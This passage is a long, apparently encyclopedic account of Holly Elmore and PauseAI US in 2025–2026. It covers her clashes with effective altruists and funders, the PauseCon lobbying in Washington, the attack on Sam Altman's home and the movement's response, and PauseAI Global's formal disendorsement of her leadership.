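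Elmore's December 2025 interview with Foom, *The moral critic of the AI industry*, opens with the case of a man who had published a long explanation of his decision to join Anthropic, although he thought AI had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. The interviewer found his reasoning anguished, but began to wonder whether sympathy had been a mistake after Elmore called it "grade A cope". In her farewell to the forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, she wrote that she had been hypocritical to call others deluded for trying to influence AI companies from within while she was trying to do the same with effective altruism. She added that anyone who wanted to work with PauseAI would now have to do so on its terms.

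A salary and a circle of colleagues probably affect people's judgment. But Elmore's version of the argument is hard to test, because a careful defense of working at Anthropic counts as further evidence that Anthropic has captured whoever wrote it.

Elmore makes a similar charge against funders. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. She says that in 2023 it gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, that it lied to her, and that it did so because it serves Anthropic's interests. She offered no documents, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have replied publicly. There is a real conflict of interest, since Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested early in Anthropic, as did Tallinn.

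However, an investment does not establish why a funder turned someone down. One forum member observed that a refusal could mean strong opposition or that an applicant fell just short. A donor who reviewed 28 organizations in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) shared some of Elmore's suspicion, and thought that Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to fund policy groups that prioritized extinction risk or worked against AI companies. Someone who had evaluated a grant at Open Philanthropy then pointed out that it had recently recommended funding for Palisade Research, which, like PauseAI US, was among the donor's five favorites.

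The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant. Tallinn kept a good deal of control, since he specified how far he would defer to each evaluator and could adjust the grants that software calculated from the answers. The round recommended $34.33 million in grants. PauseAI US does not appear among the recipients, and it is unclear whether it applied. Bias toward the industry is not an obvious explanation for its absence, because the evaluators included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which itself wants an international halt.

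The fund's 2026 round is even harder to reconcile with Elmore's theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to PauseAI Global of $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz, together more than three times the annual budget Elmore had projected. The same list shows nothing for PauseAI US in 2024, 2025 or 2026, but it also omits the speculation grants she reported, so it is not a complete record of her funding. None of this disproves her account of 2023, but Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, have now funded a campaign to halt frontier AI, which would be strange if their investments ruled out supporting a pause.

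Some funders may dislike mass politics. Another applicant in the 2024 round, which also planned to reach the general public, reported that an evaluator worried about effective altruism "getting swamped by normies", meaning outsiders who would need a lot explained to them. A funder with no financial stake in AI could have the same worry about PauseAI US.

Elmore's last complaint is that people demand rigor to avoid asking themselves whether a pause is right. If they can make her look incompetent, she thinks, they don't have to consider her proposal. She noted that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then dismissed the idea because the protests were small. She had also spent a lot of time answering questions from forum members before their 2024 vote on where to donate. PauseAI US ranked well but won none of the prize money, although some people who read her answers donated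 separately. She did not take part in 2025 and said the main reason was a death in her family.

### What her critics answered

Several people who replied to Elmore's December post liked PauseAI but were dismayed by how she had written about them. She had addressed effective altruists as a whole as "you" and said they cared more about working at AI companies than about helping anyone. One reader answered that he did not identify as an effective altruist, was undecided about a pause, and agreed with her about conflicts of interest. He said that being told he was "just wrong" had irritated him and given him no argument to consider. Elmore replied, "Sometimes the truth irritates," and he said that this gave him no reason to trust whatever irritated him.

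Elmore plainly misjudged another critic, an ally, when she accused him of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. An acquaintance of his replied that the critic had worked with De Simone on a project defending grassroots outreach to Congress, and was just the sort of person PauseAI US should hire in Washington.

One forum member pointed to the 2024 vote and to the generally positive scores on Elmore's posts about AI, which also fit poorly with the picture of a movement united against her. Elmore replied that younger and less involved members did like the idea, as she believed 70 to 80 percent of the public do once someone explains it. Her quarrel was with the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members work on AI safety directly. This claim is more plausible than the one in her post, and she might have had an easier time if she had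 started with it.

Even that core disagrees with her for different reasons. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025, another member guessed that most effective altruists thought a pause would increase the overall risk but also disliked AI companies' racing and opposition to regulation. The member cited Carl Shulman, a well-known researcher on AI risk. Elmore replied that Shulman had written to her to clarify that he objected to one country or company pausing alone, which PauseAI does not propose.

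Critics also warned that Elmore's tone was driving supporters away. One asked her to consider whether her donors had come through her angry posts or through her earlier ones arguing for a pause. Another reader thought the anger probably did attract people who were tired of the movement's professional culture and wanted someone to say so. Elmore said she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, "not bc I was nice to them". She added that PauseAI did not need people who were conflicted about it.

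Shapira, a friendly interviewer, had similar doubts. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, he asked whether Elmore risked alienating allies for little benefit, though he credited her with a record of moving the Overton window. In that episode she accused several respected figures of selling out, including Shapira and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators in 2025. There is no sign that her criticism lost her a grant, but AI safety is a small field, and she often shames people whose help or money she could use.

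The complaint about evidence is harder for Elmore to dismiss. One commenter asked what PauseAI US had achieved, what it had cost, and, if nobody had the numbers, why she was so confident. The group mostly publishes counts of its activity, such as calls, meetings and local groups. Elmore has a point that people can demand more proof from a protest group than from a research institute they already admire, and the same commenter thought the whole field paid too little attention to cost-effectiveness. But a donor deciding where to send $1,000 still needs some reason to think another 50 meetings would change a vote.

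The critic of the 2024 Pentagon protest was harsher. In the comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he said PauseAI US was likely to do more harm than good because its leaders could not avoid actions that might backfire. He also criticized PauseAI's website for claiming that AI-assisted hackers would more likely than not shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. He thought this claim would make anyone who knew about cybersecurity stop listening, and PauseAI Global's leaders corrected it after he spoke to them. At the time, he was raising money for his own organization, which was also on the donor's short list. The donor did not change his mind. He thought a more competent protest group was imaginable, but that most real ones would be worse.

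Another commenter said it was unsurprising that people chose different strategies, since reasonable people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research companies will allow, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore thought the disagreement went deeper. In her view, effective altruists assume that safety work means staying on good terms with the companies, and they treat anything less than a full international pause as failure for PauseAI. She described her approach as one that "works at all doses". The commenter replied that he and many others in the movement would consider a large public campaign a success even without a full pause. If he was right, the two sides were much closer than her post suggested, and they differed mainly over whether PauseAI US was actually building such a campaign.

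### AI companies and safety research

Elmore's view of capture is now the group's policy. At PauseCon, its 2026 conference in Washington, the organizers told volunteers that PauseAI does not work with AI companies because such work is too vulnerable to industry influence. When a congressional staffer asked one group of volunteers how PauseAI engaged with the companies, the official answer was "we don't". The policy protects PauseAI US from the pressures Elmore describes and makes its position easy to explain, but the group must rely on others to learn what happens inside the companies.

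The organizers said that they "cautiously support some" technical research. A participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute understood them to be cautious because some research labeled as safety actually makes AI more capable, and some depends on AI companies for computing power and access to models. Elmore goes further and expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause, under regulators with real power over the companies.

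A commenter on the participant's account of the conference called this attitude "insane". He argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, matters far more than any boost it might give to capabilities. Many researchers don't believe in the danger and will carry on regardless, he said, and better hardware makes their job easier every year. He thought that worried researchers who abstain delay AI only slightly and lose the chance to make it safe. In his view, only an international agreement could stop AI development, and abstaining does nothing to bring one about.

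The participant replied that he supported many kinds of alignment research and thought it worth trying, though he expected most of it to fail. He objected to projects such as automating AI research, which he thought would speed up the danger and do little for safety. He also suspected that alignment was too far behind to catch up in time, even with much more money. Much therefore depends on whether a treaty or a technical solution is less likely.

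PauseAI US has some reason to agree with the commenter. If, as it expects, it mostly wins measures weaker than a treaty, companies will keep building more powerful systems, and someone will have to work out how to make them safe.

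## Congress, the attack on Sam Altman's home and relations with PauseAI Global (2026)

In April 2026, De Simone arranged congressional meetings for at least sixty volunteers over two days, during what PauseAI US called its biggest event of the year.

### PauseCon

PauseCon ran in Washington from April 11 to 14. PauseAI US billed it as its first national conference on grassroots lobbying, which means getting constituents to call, write to or meet their representatives. Volunteers came from places including New York, California, Boise and Anchorage, and described what had worked at home. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival. Another had set up a table with a petition, and passers-by who saw "AI" on the banner wanted to know whether it was for or against AI. Many signed as soon as they heard it was against. This suggests that many people dislike AI, though those who sign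 that quickly may not care much about a treaty.

The participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who attended in a personal capacity, wrote a long account of the week. He is sympathetic to the group and agreed with its platform more than online arguments had led him to expect. The organizers told volunteers to ask for a treaty outright, obey the law and speak frankly about their fears. In her talk, Elmore recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". He found this slightly at odds with the rest of the workshop, which taught people to have polite, professional conversations.

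Connor Leahy, a guest speaker who campaigns against superintelligence, suggested saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The attendee thought this distinction was for think-tank experts and noted that "treaty" fits on a sign. Leahy also recalled a staffer who asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". He answered that pausing alone would obviously be dumb and that the US and China should negotiate, as rivals did in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly found this worth thinking about.

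Volunteers were to first ask each office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI, centered on the United States and China. They would then ask the member of Congress to acknowledge publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act came last, as the moderate option, which makes it harder to mistake the compromise for the main demand.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a program at the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models, and any company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The bill would not stop a company from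 training a larger model. The attendee had heard some people call it solid regulation and others call it a messaging bill, meant mainly to make a point. The bill had been stuck for a while in the Senate Commerce Committee. Volunteers with a senator on that committee were to push for a floor vote, and those whose members of Congress sat on foreign affairs committees were to request a hearing on extinction and a possible treaty.

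The attendee mostly met staff from New Jersey's delegation. He thought they asked good questions, including how soon he expected dangerous systems. Nobody in Senator Cory Booker's office was available, so the attendee's group left with a contact for later. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas had agreed to meet in person, but a vote delayed her and she could only stop by to say hello. De Simone explained the policy to her staff while the attendee explained the technology, which convinced him that pairs work better than one person doing both.

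He could not tell how well the meetings had gone, because staffers are hard to read and it is their job to be friendly. All his representatives were Democrats, with little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. Some New Jersey volunteers got a lead on at least two more offices, but he named no member of Congress who agreed to a request that week. Another organizer at the conference had followed up with his representative's office for weeks before it gave its support, so the visits may have been useful mainly as introductions. If PauseCon was typical, most of the "meetings with lawmakers" in the total that PauseAI US reports were with staff.

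On the Monday afternoon, volunteers rallied on the Capitol's West Front Lawn with a permit from the Capitol Police. PauseAI US had promised its largest demonstration ever. There seems to be no published head count, though *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, PauseAI DC's sign-up page for the event, showed 53 people registered in March. The attendee wrote that some passers-by stopped to talk but few others showed interest, and guessed that people in Washington see too many protests to care. He still thought the rally succeeded because it made the volunteers feel part of a movement. It seems to have done less to reach the public. Reporters did take an interest in PauseAI US that week, but mostly because of the attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco.

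### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, the day before PauseCon opened, someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to shatter its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building, as Goldman reported five days later. He had joined PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

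PauseAI condemned the attack, said none of the messages explicitly called for violence and denied that the suspect had ever been a member. Stop AI also condemned the attack. It said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting there when he heard it would.

Elmore learned of the attack when she landed in Washington and people started asking her about it. She felt "really smeared", and pointed out that the server was a public, global one, separate from her own group's organizing channels. She added that the suspect had taken no further steps toward becoming a volunteer. This fits the procedure PauseAI describes, in which someone invites each new volunteer to a one-on-one call and then finds them a group or team. But PauseAI also says that most of the international group's coordination happens on Discord, so the suspect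 had been posting in its main meeting place, even if he never held a role there.

The movement already had reason to worry about violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers told the police that Sam Kirchner, a Stop AI co-founder who had once protested with Elmore, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both its founders in 2025.

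Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the movement's message. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and, by Weiss-Blatt's account, urges activists to understand how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt granted that Elmore never advocates violence but argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose. She asked how long those spreading the fear expected to avoid responsibility.

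Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and risky to dismiss their concerns. He said the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines.

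Lubrano's reply does not quite answer Weiss-Blatt's charge, which is about what the groups say. The suspect's message about midnight does sound like the movement's language. But he posted it on a server where he could have found lawful work to do, and he apparently never took any on. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because it gives people something to do other than violence. One case cannot show whether the movement's rhetoric encourages violence more than its organizing prevents it. If the danger is real, the risk of a violent reaction is a reason to describe it carefully, but hardly a reason to hide it. Three days after the attack, PauseAI US volunteers were still talking to congressional staff about extinction.

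Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign, also organized larger peaceful marches in San Francisco that year, in March and July. Stop AI joined the first, but it is unclear what part PauseAI US played in either. The March turnout was several times larger than any published count for Elmore's own protests in the city, which suggests that the cause no longer depended on her to draw crowds there.

### One name, two organizations

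To follow Elmore's explanation about the Discord server, the public had to understand a distinction that was clear enough on paper but that few people outside the movement knew about. In 2024, Elmore told members of the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI was the name of the whole movement, and that hers was a separate legal entity and "the official PauseAI of the United States". PauseAI Global described much the same arrangement, in which its international entity ran the main website and social media accounts, while national groups set their own strategy and typically had their own website, accounts and legal entity. National leaders met regularly to coordinate.

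But the two groups also drew on each other's reputation. In early 2026, PauseAI still presented Elmore's group as one of its national organizations, "each running their own campaigns while we coordinate globally", and counted one of her protests among its own milestones. The name PauseCon came from a training event that PauseAI Global hosted in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute funded both groups and had become PauseAI Global's largest single funder. The American group was richer for most of this time. PauseAI Global put its total spending over three years, across more than 15 countries, at under $600,000, whereas PauseAI US was already spending about half that amount each year by late 2024.

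By then Maxime Fournes had become chief executive of PauseAI Global. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* introduces him as a former machine learning engineer who had led the French group and become a familiar voice in French media. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they cannot stop, and notes that Fournes and many of PauseAI's staff and volunteers used to work in it. An organization with that background has good reason to make leaving the industry easy. Elmore was moving in the opposite direction. In June 2026, she published a series of newsletter posts defending "callouts", her term for publicly criticizing individuals, and wrote that to hesitate "would be to sell out the entire world for their comfort".

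Around mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes appealed for money to keep PauseAI Global going past October in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They noted that the post did not concern PauseAI US, "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". They explained their own approach using social movement strategist Bill Moyer's view that a durable movement needs rebels to force an issue onto the public agenda, reformers to work inside institutions, and "change agents" to organize ordinary citizens. They placed PauseAI Global among the change agents and said its protests show politicians how many people care and are not acts of rebellion. Elmore's lobbying would also fit the change agent role, but her attacks on individuals look more like a rebel's work.

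PauseAI Global was gentler than PauseAI US, but not always more open about extinction. It helped run a protest of about 300 people in London in February 2026, and a participant complained that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned extinction. PauseAI US told its volunteers to raise extinction in every congressional meeting.

Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without understanding what the American group did. He thought the appeal left out how closely the two had developed together, and that an organization asking for money should be more candid. He also said that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended and had compared him to a supporter of slavery, and that neither group would stand up against this. He said he would give PauseAI Global nothing as long as it kept the name and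 left out its history with the American group.

Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, defended Elmore by saying that people who join AI companies hear almost nothing but praise on X, where she posts most of her criticism, and that some skepticism does them good. A critic called this a dishonest deflection, since Kasten was complaining about personal attacks, not about the view that working at an AI company is wrong. A prospective donor who read Elmore's posts liked many of them and thought the movement was probably better off with her in it. Even Kasten had told some people that, given their values, donating to PauseAI US made sense.

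Another reader linked to a December 2024 X post by Elmore and asked why the two groups were separate. A colleague of Fournes replied that Fournes knew the history best and would answer when he returned from leave. He does not seem to have done so before relations broke down.

### The break

By early September 2026, PauseAI Global's chief executive had emailed supporters that the organization "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A volunteer posted the email on LessWrong as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI Global was criticizing Elmore's leadership, not her volunteers, and hoped to build more with supporters in the United States. It endorsed pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with nonviolence. It also argued that the AI safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause,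 and that the movement should make this easy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that in PauseAI Global's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organization's name to do it. In her interview with Shapira, Elmore had named him as one of the people selling out the cause, so he was not neutral. Someone interested in PauseAI's British group had been reluctant to join because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed her hostility. This is better evidence that she was driving supporters away from the movement, though it is only one person's experience.

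Many who disliked Elmore's conduct also disliked the reasoning in the email. They pointed out that people judge character by actions, and that a movement has to judge character to know whom to trust. One commenter proposed that organizations state facts anyone can check, such as a company abandoning a safety commitment, and leave judgments of character to individuals. This seems sensible, but it would not have protected Elmore, because she had said that her posts on X "represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". Shapira defended her more warmly. He agreed that she sometimes judged people without explaining her reasoning enough, but said that she made it easier for him and others to speak up by going further than anyone else.

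The longest argument was about Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, which one commenter said included safety researchers. Elmore had imagined a disaster that would turn the public against the industry, and had recalled that the defendants at Nuremberg also claimed to have broken no existing law. Some readers took this as a call for state violence. Another replied that a criminal trial is a society's alternative to violence, although he wanted prosecutors to use existing laws against reckless endangerment. The stronger objections were practical. People who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to stop, and safety researchers inside the companies might supply evidence for a pause campaign to show politicians if they were not threatened with trial.

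Money may also have influenced the decision. One commenter said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to fund advocacy groups and had told PauseAI Global so. The commenter suspected that PauseAI Global wrote the email out of fear of upsetting big funders. The fund's 2026 round included large grants to PauseAI Global, but it is unclear whether PauseAI Global knew about them when it sent the email, so they don't settle whether the suspicion is correct.

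Other commenters hoped the two groups could now play good cop and bad cop, though sharing a name makes this difficult. One suggested that a funder persuade Elmore to give up the name and start a more polemical organization. Another thought PauseAI Global should consider renaming itself, but worried that this would reward bad behavior. PauseAI US was still using the name in October.

The break also hurts PauseAI Global, which has now disowned the leaders of the group best placed to advocate in the United States. A reader of PauseAI Global's appeal for funds had held back from donating because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, where PauseAI Global does not operate. He guessed, while admitting he had no evidence, that advocacy in America was three times as likely to bring about a treaty as advocacy in Australia.

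### PauseAI US at the end of 2026

PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in April and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. By October it reported having founded more than 50, a figure that may include groups that no longer meet. Elmore, De Simone and Cuba were its only employees in mid-2026. A staff member said then that its top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

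In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US for raising public awareness and building community engagement. The grant is close to half of the annual budget Elmore had projected in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a large share for a group that counts its variety of donors as a strength. After the email in September, one commenter thought PauseAI US might run out of money, because many people were already unhappy with Elmore and it would not take much more to deter funders.

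On November 25, Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety given its urgency and potential. Gates, who founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control, added that organizations short of money can become too cautious to act when they get the chance, and that new funding would be most useful within weeks. This argument supports the field as a whole but does little to help a donor choose between PauseAI US and its rivals, because the groups wrote most of their own entries and nobody checked them independently.

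Elmore was still seeking allies whose demands were more limited than hers. On September 5, she published a conversation with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. Marcus wanted to pause OpenAI because he thought the company could not be trusted, but he was not ready to pause AI in general.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to Elmore's own position, also drew attention that month. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a private citizen's petition with 645 signatures, urged senators to co-sponsor it. The petition called for an outright ban, a pause on advanced development, a new cabinet-level agency and a push for a worldwide ban. It is unclear whether PauseAI US has endorsed the bill. Endorsing it would be natural for a group that wants to make a halt respectable in Congress, but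 it would carry some risk. Elmore's greatest worry in 2023 was that a pause would become a partisan cause, and Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a sponsor from each party. A U.S. ban that took effect before other countries agreed to one would also be the unilateral halt that Elmore says PauseAI does not propose.
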